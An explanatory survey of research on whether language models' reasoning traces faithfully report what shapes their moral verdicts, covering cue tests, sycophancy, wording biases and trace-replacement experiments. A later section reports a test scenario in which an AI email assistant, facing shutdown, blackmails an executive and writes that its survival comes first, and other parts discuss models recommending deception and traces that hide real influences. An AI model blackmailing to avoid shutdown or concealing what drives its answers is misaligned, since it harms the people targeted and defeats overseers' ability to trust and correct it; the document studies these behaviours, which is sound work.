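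If a model's written reasoning influences its verdicts, they will often differ depending on whether the reasoning comes before or after the verdict. If the order never changes the verdicts, the reasoning might have no influence on them. But a difference doesn't show that the argument in the reasoning caused it, since changes in wording or prompt layout can also change verdicts.

An order effect limits what a reader can infer from an explanation written after the verdict. A model might tell a man he was at fault because he ignored his girlfriend's autonomy, when it would have cleared him if it had written its reasons first. The explanation would then be a poor guide to the model's other verdicts on such behaviour, even if it correctly described what drove this one. To show that it was wrong about this verdict too, a researcher would have to find a factor that moved the verdict and check whether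 the explanation presents that factor as a reason, as Cushman and colleagues did with people.

### What it excuses that people rationalize too

People often defend moral judgments with reasons that did not produce them, and a language model that does the same is not necessarily lying or bad at moral judgment. Nisbett and Schachter's participants gave false explanations with no apparent wish to deceive. The people in Cushman and colleagues' study quite reliably distinguished intended harm from side effects, a distinction that many philosophers defend, although most could not explain what they were doing. A reason given after a judgment can also still be a good one. In Haidt's account, such reasons can change other people's judgments, and a user can likewise weigh a language model's argument on its merits.

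But the comparison does not make the model's explanation better evidence of what produced its verdict. The human studies give us reason to doubt people's explanations, so a model that explains itself only as reliably as people do deserves the same doubt. The studies also don't show where a model's explanations will fail. People could state the action principle far more often than the intention principle, but a model learned to explain itself in a different way and may have trouble stating different principles.

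People who cannot account for a judgment sometimes admit it. Some of Haidt's listeners said that they just knew, and 22% of the justifications for the intention pairs expressed uncertainty. An admission like this gives the listener a reason not to rely on the explanation. Samway and colleagues required models to give reasoning with every decision, and asked again, up to ten times in all, when a model refused or broke the format, so we can't tell from their results how often a model would admit to having no reason if it had the chance.

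We also have to rely on explanations more often with people than with models. Hall and colleagues needed glue and a hidden slip of paper to find out what their participants would say about an opinion they had not expressed, and they could not run the same person through the same conversation a hundred times. Researchers can do this with a model, and can change one sentence of the dilemma or the trace each time. A company that offers a model for moral advice could run such tests before release, so it has less excuse than a person for presenting an unchecked explanation as the reason for a verdict.

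## Influences on the verdict that the reasoning leaves out

Readers cannot tell what an explanation omits unless they already know what influenced the verdict. Researchers can ensure they know the influence by introducing it themselves, as Nisbett and Schachter did with their placebo. With a language model, they can usually do this by adding a sentence to the prompt.

### Adding a cue and checking the text

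To run the mention test, a researcher records a model's answer to a plain question and asks again with a cue added, such as a professor's opinion. If the answer changes to the cued option, the researcher checks whether the stated reasoning credits the cue. The usual score is

acknowledgement rate = (answers that changed to the cued option and credit the cue) / (all answers that changed to the cued option)

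Tests of whether a model's reasoning mentions a cue exclude answers that stay the same, since the model need not mention a cue that had no effect. *CRoS* (2026), which presents a training method for more faithful reasoning, uses two safeguards. Its hints always point to a wrong answer on questions that the model answered correctly without them, so the model's own errors are less likely to be mistaken for effects of the hint. The questions are also open-ended, because a model can guess the hinted answer when there are only a few options. Moral dilemmas seldom allow either safeguard, because they have no agreed answer key and most experiments offer two options. A model will therefore often give the cued verdict even without the cue.

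The method's early results come from tasks without moral content. Turpin and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and found that models rarely mentioned the features that had biased their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes both studies and extends the second to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

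These rates depend heavily on the grader. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three graders to the same 10,276 changed answers. A search for set phrases such as "the professor suggested" found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. When a panel of three models also read the traces that contained no such phrase, the figure rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, judged that it did in 69.7%. The panel method and Claude differed most on hints from an authority, at 97.3% and 53.9% respectively. The ranking of models also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first on one method and seventh on the other.

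Much of the disagreement concerns traces that mention the professor's view but argue on other grounds. If the view did change the answer, such a trace still leaves out its influence, because it doesn't present the view as a reason. Claude's question is therefore more relevant, although Claude has only the text to judge from and can misread it.

A model's final reply is less informative than its reasoning trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched traces and replies for keywords related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed one. A keyword appeared in the trace but not the reply in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. Some keywords, such as "source" and "pattern", can easily occur in a long trace by chance, and a short reply leaves out most of a trace anyway. Still, someone reading only the replies would have found no sign of the hint in about two-thirds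 of cases.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, brought the method closer to moral advice. Their cues reveal the user's outlook, including whether the user leans towards utilitarian or deontological ethics. The cue appears either in the user's message or in material that a tool returns, such as the user's emails, and it either states the preference or leaves the model to infer it. A trace passes only if it records a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. If F is the share of answers that follow the preference and V is the share of those answers whose trace records the decision, then the share that follow the preference without recording the decision is F × (1 − V).

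All 15 open-weight models recorded the decision to adapt to the user's preference less often when the cue came through a tool or when they had to infer it. An assistant that can read a user's emails might therefore adapt its moral advice to the user's ethics without mentioning it in the trace. However, the answers matched the user's preference only 43% to 58% of the time, depending on the condition. An answer that takes one of two sides can match by coincidence, so in some cases there may have been no such decision to record.

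### Matched cues for each option

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) accounts for coincidence by comparing rates over many trials. In the main task, triage, a model chooses which of two groups to save from death. The groups have one to ten people each and differ in age, gender, wealth, handedness or nationality. Each choice is presented without a cue, with a cue favouring group A, and with the same cue favouring group B. The researchers ran every combination of group sizes, in both orders, with eight repeats of each comparison. They tested DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, each with and without reasoning.

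For each of the seven kinds of cue, the table shows the average size of the shift on the triage task, regardless of direction, and how often a statistically significant shift went against the cue.

| Cue | What the prompt adds | Average shift (points) | Significant shifts that went against the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| User preference | The user would personally prefer to save group A | 15.6 | 10.1% |
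| Emotional appeal | Favouring group A would make the user really happy | 15.6 | 8.1% |
| Virtue appeal | A helpful and thoughtful AI would favour group A | 16.2 | 31.4% |
| Survey | People in a recent survey preferred saving group A | 10.7 | 30.9% |
| Weak evidence | The user thinks they heard that people prefer this | 6.7 | 37.5% |
| Role-play | The model is told that it belongs to group A | 18.8 | 5.0% |
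| Few-shot examples | Three earlier choices save group A although it is smaller | 21.1 | 9.0% |

The researchers measured each effect in two ways. Let f₀(d) be the share of trials in which the model chooses group d without a cue, and f_d(d) the share when the cue favours d. The shift in the choice rate is

Δ_d = f_d(d) − f₀(d)

The second measure, steerability, uses odds, meaning the number of choices for d divided by the number against it. With r₀(d) for the odds without the cue and r_d(d) for the odds with it,

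s(d) = log r_d(d) − log r₀(d)

The researchers add 0.5 to both counts so that the odds stay defined when a model always chooses the same group. The two measures differ most near the extremes. For example, a move from 90% to 99% is nine percentage points, but it multiplies the odds by eleven.

A cue backfires when s(d) is below zero, meaning it made the group it favours less likely to be chosen. The difference s(B) − s(A) measures how much easier a model is to push towards B than towards A. In the researchers' worked example, a model saves the young 60% of the time without a cue. A cue for the young raises this to 80%, so s(young) = ln 4 − ln 1.5 ≈ 0.98. A cue for the old raises their share from 40% to 45%, so s(old) ≈ 0.20. With the young as A and the old as B, the difference is −0.78, so the model is much easier to push towards the young.

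The researchers also adapted two existing tests. BBQ tests for stereotypes by having the model choose which of two people fits a description when the story doesn't give enough information to tell. DailyDilemmas contains everyday moral choices, and there the cues favoured a value such as honesty rather than a group. The cues shifted the rates by an average of 15.0 points on triage, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Rerunning the prompts without cues moved the rates by 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points, so chance explains little of the shifts.

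A model that looked impartial without a cue was often easier to push in one direction than the other. Where the triage choices were close to evenly split, cues in the two directions had significantly different effects in 44% of conditions. Grok without reasoning saved men and women about equally often. Telling it that it was male changed nothing, but when told it was female, it saved the women 99% of the time.

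Backfires, in which a cue moved verdicts away from the option it favored, made up 17.7% of significant effects on triage, 10.5% on BBQ and 0.2% on DailyDilemmas. They were most common in GPT-5.2 without reasoning, where they made up 75% of the significant effects on triage. DeepSeek had almost none. GPT-5.2 saved the young in 58% of trials without a cue and in 74% after the user said they preferred to save the old. The same reversal appeared in all ten rewordings of the user's remark.

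Switching on reasoning reduced the steering effect of user preferences, emotional appeals and role-play by an average of 65% on triage, but only slightly on BBQ. It made few-shot examples more than three times as strong on both tasks. In their traces, models tended to discount social pressure on principle but to treat the examples as evidence of a hidden rule. For example, when the examples favoured right-handed people, Grok looked for a hypothesis under which right-handed people would be worth more. Qwen with reasoning often failed to give a valid answer after few-shot examples. On wealth, this happened in 61% of trials when the examples favoured the rich and in 15% when they favoured the poor, so its remaining answers are a skewed sample.

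When a model saved the smaller group under a cue and its trace gave an identifiable main reason, that reason was usually the cue. Other traces didn't mention the cue, including in some comparisons where the model's choices shifted a lot. Some of these shifts are noise, because each comparison rests on about eight answers with the cue and eight without. When models argued against the cue in their traces, its median effect was zero, which suggests that models that reject a cue in writing often do resist it.

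Many of the triage backfires came with arguments about fairness or discrimination. A cue favouring the rich may lead a model to think about inequality and save the poor. A trace that covers only inequality omits the cue that prompted the argument, as the slanted trace in the COVID example did.

### Asking the model whether the cue mattered

Blandfort and colleagues also asked models, after a choice, whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence the decision and, if so, whether it had affected the choice. The replies are therefore post-hoc explanations. They tested only GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, both without reasoning, and used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify the replies. In 78% of 5,200 trials from conditions with a significant backfire, the model named the cue and denied that it had any effect.

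The researchers present this as a conflict between what models state and what their choices reveal. But a shift in the rate doesn't show that the cue changed each choice. Suppose that a cue raises the share of choices for an option from 40% to 55%. Imagine running each of 100 trials with and without the cue, keeping the random draws the same. Only 40 trials produce the option without the cue, so at least 15 of the 55 that produce it with the cue would have gone the other way. In general, if the rate rises from f₀ to f₁,

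minimum share of these choices due to the cue = (f₁ − f₀) / f₁

In the example this is 15/55, or 27%. If the cue never turned a trial away from the option, the share is exactly 27%, and a model would be right to deny the cue's effect in the other 73% of these choices. But the share could be much higher if the cue pushed different trials in opposite directions, and the rates alone can't rule that out.

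In one real backfire, the user's preference for the old raised GPT-5.2's choices for the young from 58% to 74%, so it changed at least 16 trials in every 100. GPT-5.2 denied an effect in 83% of its triage backfire trials. If it did so at that rate here, the 17 trials without a denial could include all 16 that changed, and every denial could be true. Few-shot examples favouring the poor produced a larger backfire, raising the same model's choices for the rich from 15% to 40%, so at least 25 trials in 100 changed. At the same rate of denial, at most 17 of the changed trials would lack a denial, so at least eight of the 83 denials, or about 10%, would be false.

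Two denials that the researchers quote as examples are probably true in this sense. In both, a cue favoured elderly people, and GPT-5.2 replied that it had chosen the other group because it was larger, by three to two in one case and seven to six in the other. Without any cue, GPT-5.2 chose the larger group in more than 95% of such comparisons, so it would almost certainly have made the same two choices if the cues had been absent.

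"Did it affect your choice?" can also mean "Did it make your choice more or less likely?" A denial is then false whenever the cue changed the probabilities, even if the outcome would have been the same without it. But the shift may come mostly from a few combinations of group sizes, and the cue may have changed nothing in the rest.

The 78% figure therefore doesn't show that 78% of the explanations were wrong. In the same data, GPT-5.2 reported an effect on BBQ in 79% of trials from conditions where the cue had worked as intended, but in only 25% of trials from conditions where it had backfired. This suggests that the model may be checking whether its choice matches the cue and inferring an effect only when it does. If so, it is inferring a plausible explanation from the text, as Hall and colleagues' participants may have done with their altered questionnaires.

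DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern on triage, acknowledging an effect in 92% of its backfire trials. But there were only 100 of these trials, all from a single condition, so they are weak evidence about DeepSeek in general.

A stronger test would use choices that the cue almost completely reverses. If a model chose an option 5% of the time without a cue and 95% of the time with it, at least 95% of the choices made with the cue (90/95) would be due to it, and nearly every denial of its influence would be false. A large shift is not enough if the model already chose the option often without the cue. In one extreme case, a single sentence raised DeepSeek's rate on a BBQ task from 47% to 95%, but the minimum share of choices due to the cue is only 51%.

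### Moral sycophancy

Several of these cues rely on a model's tendency to go along with the user or other people, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested whether models yield more often when the cue favours the right answer. They told nine models that experts or a majority favoured an answer, without saying why. Sometimes this was the answer the benchmark counts as right, and sometimes it was the other one. On factual questions, strong versions of these cues led models to correct 40.2% of their wrong answers and abandon 31.8% of their right ones. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%.

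Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can be pushed away from the benchmark's moral answers as easily as toward them. However, the models' answers matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time before any pressure, about what guessing between two options would achieve. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, there is no reason to expect it to give up the "wrong" ones more readily. The study does show that endorsing the opposite answer, without giving reasons, can reverse many moral verdicts. This reversed 41.2% of the benchmark-matching answers to which the model had given a probability above 0.9.

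Who is asking can affect the verdict a model gives, even when no one argues for a particular answer. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), seven models judged people's conduct independently and also replied to those people. Models that had judged the conduct wrong often didn't say so in the reply. If such a reply gives only reasons taken from the person's story, it omits the influence of who was asking.

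Telling a model not to be sycophantic does not reliably work. *SWAY* (2026) reports that an instruction against sycophancy made a Llama model more sycophantic and made two Claude models more likely to disagree with the user. The Claude models' verdicts still depended on the user's view, but in the opposite direction. Sycophancy can also vary with the moral content. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that models that read images usually yielded more to the user when the image came with a morally right context, although this was less consistent on one of its two datasets.

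### Biases from the form of the question

A question can influence a model's answer even if nobody adds a cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) gave models 4,834 pairs of factual questions whose correct answers are opposite. In one pair, the questions were whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both. It justified the first answer by comparing hemispheres and the second by claiming that "south of" means little between continents.

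The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 points between the two questions and the errors followed the model's general tendency to answer yes or no to questions of that type. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers caution that reversing a question may lead a model to recall different facts, and that those facts would then determine its answer.

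Models' answers to moral questions can also depend on wording. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. According to Huang's (2026) *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, the models too often said yes to both or no to both, and the wording affected them far more than it affects people. Cheung and colleagues also found that models have an exaggerated omission bias, a tendency to favour inaction over action. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers were highly sensitive to changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

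Huang separated the possible causes of the yes–no bias by running ten models on 20 dilemmas, in about 1.35 million trials. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses an act when "yes" means endorsing it, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋

Here z estimates the model's stance on the act and b estimates its bias towards answering "yes". Suppose a model says yes to "Do you approve?" 30% of the time and yes to "Do you oppose?" 30% of the time. Saying no to the second question endorses the act, so p₊ = 0.3 and p₋ = 0.7. The stance is 0 and b is −0.4, a bias towards "no", although either question alone would have suggested a nonzero stance.

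Huang also swapped the order of "yes" and "no". Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had a total bias of −0.91, close to the extreme of −1. A pull towards the word "no" contributed −0.70, and a pull towards the option printed last contributed −0.21. With thinking on, the total moved 0.70 closer to zero.

Another bias showed up only when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. With its reasoning effort set to none, GPT-5.6-Luna had a total yes–no bias of −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a bias of +0.42 towards whichever option affirmed the question. In a yes/no question, the word "yes" always goes with the affirmative verdict, so a bias against the word could cancel out a bias towards the verdict. At higher reasoning settings, the bias towards the affirmative option fell to +0.32 and then +0.22, while the total yes–no bias hardly changed.

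These biases matter most in close cases. Huang models the two probabilities as

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and θ is the model's stance as measured by separate ratings, from −1 to 1. The size of the bias is m, and a small s means that the model decides sharply. Take m = 0.2 and s = 0.2, to use invented values. At θ = 0 the model endorses the act 73% of the time in one form and 27% in the other. At θ = 0.8 the figures are 99% and 95%. So the wording has the most influence on the dilemmas where the considerations are nearly balanced, and there a model can easily find respectable reasons for either verdict.

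Huang measured verdicts rather than explanations, as did Cheung and colleagues, so their results don't show how often the stated reasoning omits these biases. A model would probably not write that it opposed euthanasia because "no" came last. Huang's remedy is to let models state their decision in their own words and have a separate model classify it. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the decisions, and the results had a median correlation of 0.87 with the models' ratings.

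### When a cue is a legitimate moral reason

Some additions to a prompt should change a verdict. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) took dilemmas about breaking a moral rule and spelled out the good consequences of breaking it, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the victims the decision-maker's family. Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. The same changes also made people in a survey of 132 more likely to break it, by 8.3 points for consequences, 10.5 for suffering and 12.2 for family. Many moral theories allow a parent to do more for their own child than for a stranger, so a model that responds to family ties is not malfunctioning. But if the model's explanation mentions only the duty to save lives, it omits the family tie that influenced the verdict.

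A model can also give a bad reason that faithfully reflects what drove its verdict. Saving the rich because the user would be happy about it is a bad reason, but a model that states it may be entirely faithful.

The same cue can be a good reason in one case and not in another. A user's preference for saving the rich is no reason to let the poor die. But one of the DailyDilemmas concerns an injured footballer who must decide whether to risk their health by playing, and if the user says they prefer the courageous option, good advice should take this into account. The average shift of 12.3 points on that test may therefore include some reasonable responses, which is hard to say of the triage shifts from user preferences. It is harder to judge whether a survey result is a good reason, because it shows what people think, which might matter for a public policy, but not that they are right.

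People disagree about whether omission bias is a mistake. Many believe that killing is worse than letting die, and the participants in Cushman and colleagues' study judged in line with that principle and could usually state it. A model that favours inaction may be applying the same principle. If the model states it, a philosopher who rejects the principle would say that the model has made a moral mistake, not that a hidden influence shaped its verdict. Yes–no bias is different because nobody thinks that the word "yes" bears on whether an act is right. The order and viewpoint effects that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found are closer to yes–no bias, except where a new viewpoint changes what the reader can infer about someone's intentions.

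Comparing cues that differ only in which group they favour can help show whether a model treats them as reasons. If a model treats surveys as evidence, they should affect its verdict whichever group they favour. Surveys about wealth changed Grok's verdicts only when they favoured saving the poor. An explanation that cited such a survey would name a real influence on the verdict, but it would leave out whatever caused one survey to have an effect and the other not to.

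## Whether the verdict depends on what the reasoning says

Adding a cue to the prompt can reveal an influence that is missing from the model's stated reasoning, but it can't show whether that reasoning affected the verdict. To test this, researchers keep the prompt fixed and change the reasoning trace. If the verdict stays the same whatever the trace contains, the verdict did not depend on the argument in it. If the verdict changes, it depended on something in the text, but it is hard to work out what.

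### Truncating, corrupting and replacing a trace

Most tests of this kind go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on science, algebra and logic and none devoted to morality. The model wrote 100 reasoning traces for each question, usually three to six sentences long, and they altered these in four ways.

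Researchers truncated each reasoning trace after every sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after the full trace, the later sentences did not decide it. The researchers also had another model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, then let the first model continue from there. An unchanged answer suggests that the first model ignored the mistake, although it may have noticed and corrected it.

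The other two alterations test whether a trace helps for some reason other than its stated reasoning. A model might benefit from the extra computation that a longer text allows, whatever the text says, so the researchers replaced traces with rows of dots. This brought no gain in accuracy. A model might also encode information in its choice of words, so the researchers had a model paraphrase the traces. The paraphrased traces worked about as well as the originals.

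The effects of truncating and corrupting the trace varied widely by task. The trace changed the final answer in more than 60% of cases on algebra problems, but in fewer than 10% on three sets of school science questions. Lanham and colleagues found little correlation between how much models relied on the trace and how much it helped them. On a set of logic questions, writing a trace raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the trace more than they did in any other task except algebra. So a moral verdict could depend heavily on the trace even if the dilemma needs no long computation.

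A moral dilemma usually has no correct answer, so researchers can't measure whether a model stays accurate when dots replace its reasoning. They can instead check whether its verdict changes, as Zaman and Srivastava did with three dots. But dots are unusual text to put in place of an argument, and accuracy fell slightly on some of Lanham and colleagues' tasks when they used them. If a verdict changes, the cause may therefore be the unusual text as well as the missing argument.

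### Expert arguments for the opposite action

*MOREBENCH* avoided this problem by replacing models' traces with fluent moral arguments. Experts wrote traces of about 500 words for 30 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. One group argued for an action assigned at random, and another argued for the alternative. The two sets of high-quality traces earned similar average grades, 0.53 and 0.55, so neither side had clearly better arguments.

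Each model first wrote its own trace and then chose an action. The researchers then replaced the trace in the thinking section with an expert's trace that either supported or opposed the model's choice, and recorded the new choice. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Model | Choices changed by an opposing trace | Choices changed by an agreeing trace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 80.7% | 2.0% |
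| GPT-5-mini (high reasoning effort) | 84.0% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 92.3% | 9.6% |

Qwen3-30B is listed in the description of the experiment, but GPT-5-mini is listed in the results. Qwen3-30B is more likely to be right, because the method requires open-weight models and GPT-5-mini is closed. The highest figure for agreeing traces is also different in the description, at 9.3%, but the difference from the results is too small to matter.

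The agreeing traces are an important control because they show that human-written text hardly changes the choice when it supports the same action. The reversals must therefore come from which action the text favours. The experiment also shows that text in the thinking section can change a model's verdict, so the prompt alone does not fix it. *MOREBENCH* goes beyond this result when it concludes that traces are likely faithful in its moral dilemmas.

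### Why a model may follow text it did not write

An essay that argues for an action also includes a conclusion, which the model might follow without using the argument. The same experts also wrote deliberately weak traces, which could help separate the effect of the argument from that of the conclusion. If weak arguments reversed as many choices as strong ones, the models would be responding mainly to the conclusion.

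On factual questions, much of a trace's influence does seem to come from its conclusion. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, had models write traces from a passage and then replaced the passage with one that supported a different answer. For example, one trace gave a false birthplace for the comedian Jimmy Fallon, taken from an edited passage, and the model then received the original passage. When the trace was in the model's thinking section, models repeated its outdated conclusion in 65.6% to 87.0% of such conflicts. In two of the models, the last line alone preserved nearly all of the trace's benefit to accuracy.

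Three models also received the same traces as part of a new message, with thinking switched off. They followed the current passage 29.9 to 60.6 percentage points more often than when the traces were in the thinking section. Removing the trace reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both arrangements, so a test that only deletes the trace would have missed this difference in deference. The difference may have more to do with order than with any special trust in the thinking section, because the new message put the passage after the trace, and this accounted for most of the difference in two of the three models. *MOREBENCH* put its experts' traces in the thinking section, where Li and colleagues found the most deference.

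The models probably did not recognise the experts' traces as somebody else's work. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that reasoning models detect changes to their traces with very modest accuracy, and do about as well with other models' altered traces as with their own. If a model treats inserted text like its own, its own text could influence the verdict just as much, but this doesn't show that it does.

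Suppose, with invented numbers for the COVID case, that a model recommends free tests 95% of the time when it must answer immediately. When it writes a trace first, it argues for free tests in 98% of traces and recommends them after 99% of those. In the other 2%, it argues for selling the tests and recommends selling after 90% of those. Overall, it recommends free tests in 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.10 ≈ 97% of cases. Writing its own traces raises its support for free tests by only two points, even though inserting an argument for selling would reverse most of its verdicts.

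A replacement test swaps the model's own reasoning trace, c, for one the experimenter chose, c′, and compares the probability of the verdict v given the prompt x in each case, M(v | x, c) and M(v | x, c′). Measuring how much the model's own reasoning matters also requires knowing how often the model would write anything like c′.

### Inserted sentences and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues address this by using text that the model would plausibly write. They studied a scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that a company executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the assistant that afternoon. The model playing the assistant can accept the decision, appeal against it or blackmail him. A second scenario gave models an opportunity to blow the whistle. In both scenarios, the model makes a moral choice by acting rather than by answering a moral question.

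The researchers inserted single sentences that might deter the model, such as a doubt or an ethical consideration, and let it continue the trace. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model's traces or from the same model's traces in a different context. All had effects close to zero. The researchers then had the model generate many possible next sentences at the same point and kept those that expressed the intended idea. These resampled sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail or whistleblowing.

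Their explanation is that a sentence from elsewhere often does not fit the surrounding reasoning, so the model ignores it or soon overrides it. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of the handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the surrounding text, compared with 11.4% of the resampled ones. Resampled sentences may also be more specific to the situation, since the model wrote them based on the preceding text. That could make them more persuasive regardless of fit.

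Differences in method may explain why handwritten sentences had near-zero effects while *MOREBENCH* found reversals. *MOREBENCH* replaced the entire trace and closed the thinking section, so the model could not reason further before answering. Macar and colleagues added one sentence to a trace that already leaned towards blackmail and let the model keep writing. The *MOREBENCH* method can exaggerate the influence of a model's own reasoning, and Macar and colleagues' method can hide it.

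Resampling also allows a test of whether a stated reason matters. Some traces contained sentences about self-preservation, such as a declaration that the assistant's survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations. Simply deleting such a sentence is not enough, because the model may express the same idea again later. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace, then compared the outcomes:

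importance(S) = D_KL[ p(outcome | S and similar sentences absent) ‖ p(outcome | S present) ]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. For self-preservation sentences it was about 0.001 to 0.003. By a standard inequality, a divergence of 0.003 means no outcome's probability changed by more than √(0.003/2), or about four percentage points. Self-preservation was also the easiest idea to remove, taking about one to four attempts. Sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect.

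Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation sentences work more as rationalizations than as causes. The sentences probably had little effect, but the aim of surviving could still have shaped the model's choice, whether or not the model wrote it down, because the emails about the shutdown remained in the prompt. In that case the sentences would accurately describe the model's aim without causing the choice themselves. The larger effect of plans is also less informative than it looks, because a trace that no longer contains any plan to blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail.

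A trace can strongly influence a decision without including the reason it favors one side. The same researchers had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job applicant, using identical résumés under names that suggested different ethnicities and genders. On average, differences in which remarks appeared in the traces accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black female and white male names. This estimate comes from a regression, not from altering the traces, so it is weaker evidence of causation. If it is right, the name affected the decision mostly by changing what the model wrote about the same résumé. Traces almost never mention such a bias, even when the decision depends on it.

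### Reasoning that makes recommendations more honest

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, studied dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, asked models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families to choose between an honest and a deceptive option. They measured the probability the model assigned to each option, either immediately after the dilemma or after the model had deliberated.

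Without deliberation, models favoured honesty about 80% of the time. Deliberation made the honest option more likely in every model family, and longer deliberation generally increased the effect, though the length made almost no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. People seem to show the opposite pattern, since they tend to be more honest under time pressure.

The researchers then tested whether the final recommendation could be predicted from the reasoning that preceded it. They took traces from Gemma 3 27B, half of which ended in honest recommendations and half in deceptive ones, and cut each just before it revealed the decision. Gemini 3 Flash, using three prompts, predicted the recommendation from the dilemma and the remaining text, which averaged 996 words. It correctly identified about 97% of the traces that ended in honest recommendations but only 53% of those that ended in deceptive ones.

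Suppose a reader does equally well with 100 traces of each kind. The reader predicts "honest" for 97 honest traces and 47 deceptive ones, and "deceptive" for 53 deceptive traces and 3 honest ones. The predictions are then right at these rates:

"honest": 97 / (97 + 47) ≈ 67%

"deceptive": 53 / (53 + 3) ≈ 95%

The traces are more informative than Yuan and colleagues suggest when they describe the 53% as no better than chance. A reader guessing at random would also call about half of the honest traces deceptive, but the raters did this to only 3%, and they were right 75% of the time overall. Reasoning that appears to favour deception is therefore a reliable warning, though reasoning that appears to favour honesty is only weak reassurance.

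In an unbalanced sample, the figures would depend on how often models are honest. If 80% of recommendations were honest and the raters' accuracy on honest and deceptive recommendations stayed the same, a prediction of "honest" would be right 89% of the time and a prediction of "deceptive" 82% of the time. A reader who ignored the trace and always guessed "honest" would be right 80% of the time. The raters also saw the dilemma, so measuring how much they learned from the trace would require their guesses from the dilemma alone.

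Part of the difficulty is that Gemma's traces usually list the pros and cons of honesty, then those of deception, and then give the decision. In one example, a babysitter has secretly fed a chicken sandwich to a vegetarian couple's child, and the parents ask who ate it. Gemma writes in the trace that a lie would protect the child and perhaps save a well-paid job, but would also be a serious ethical violation. The remaining text ends by describing a conflict between ethics and money. Gemma then recommends saying that the babysitter ate the sandwich, mainly to protect the child.

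The text that the raters saw included the reason for this verdict, but nothing there showed that it would prevail. Yuan and colleagues suggest that such decisions depend on factors that can't be read in the reasoning. Gemma may instead weigh the reasons as it announces the decision, in text that the researchers had to remove. Which way the verdict goes may even be a matter of chance at the point where they cut the reasoning, as it was after the evenly balanced essay about COVID tests. Sampling many continuations from that point would help test this.

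The asymmetry was weaker in a second test with three models, in which the researchers kept only the first 1,000 words of each trace. The raters identified 93% to 99% of honest endings and 70% to 81% of deceptive ones. Many of these traces revealed the decision in those 1,000 words, so the higher figures for deception aren't evidence that Gemma is an exception.

### Why deliberation might favour honesty

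Yuan and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. The model's possible internal states can be pictured as points in a space, each leading to one recommendation or the other. They hypothesize that honest recommendations occupy large, stable regions and deceptive ones occupy smaller or more scattered regions. Writing a trace moves the model through the space, and it is more likely to leave a small region than a large one. The trace would then promote honesty partly because writing it changes the model's internal state, regardless of the arguments it contains.

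In support, they also reworded the dilemmas, sampled new traces and added random noise to the models' internal activations. Each change reversed deceptive recommendations more often than honest ones. The researchers then blended the internal states at the ends of pairs of traces that had reached the same recommendation. In Gemma 3 12B, that recommendation stayed more likely than not along every path between two honest states, but not along 16% of the paths between deceptive states. Qwen 3 4B showed no such difference until the researchers added noise, and then the difference was small.

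The result for new traces follows from how common honesty is. Two traces sampled from the same prompt are equally likely to come in either order, so

P(deceptive, then honest) = P(honest, then deceptive)

If 80% of recommendations are honest, deceptive ones must flip four times as often as honest ones on average, whatever causes the flips. The geometric account could still explain why honesty is common, but these flips don't add evidence for it. Blended states provide more independent evidence, though from few models.

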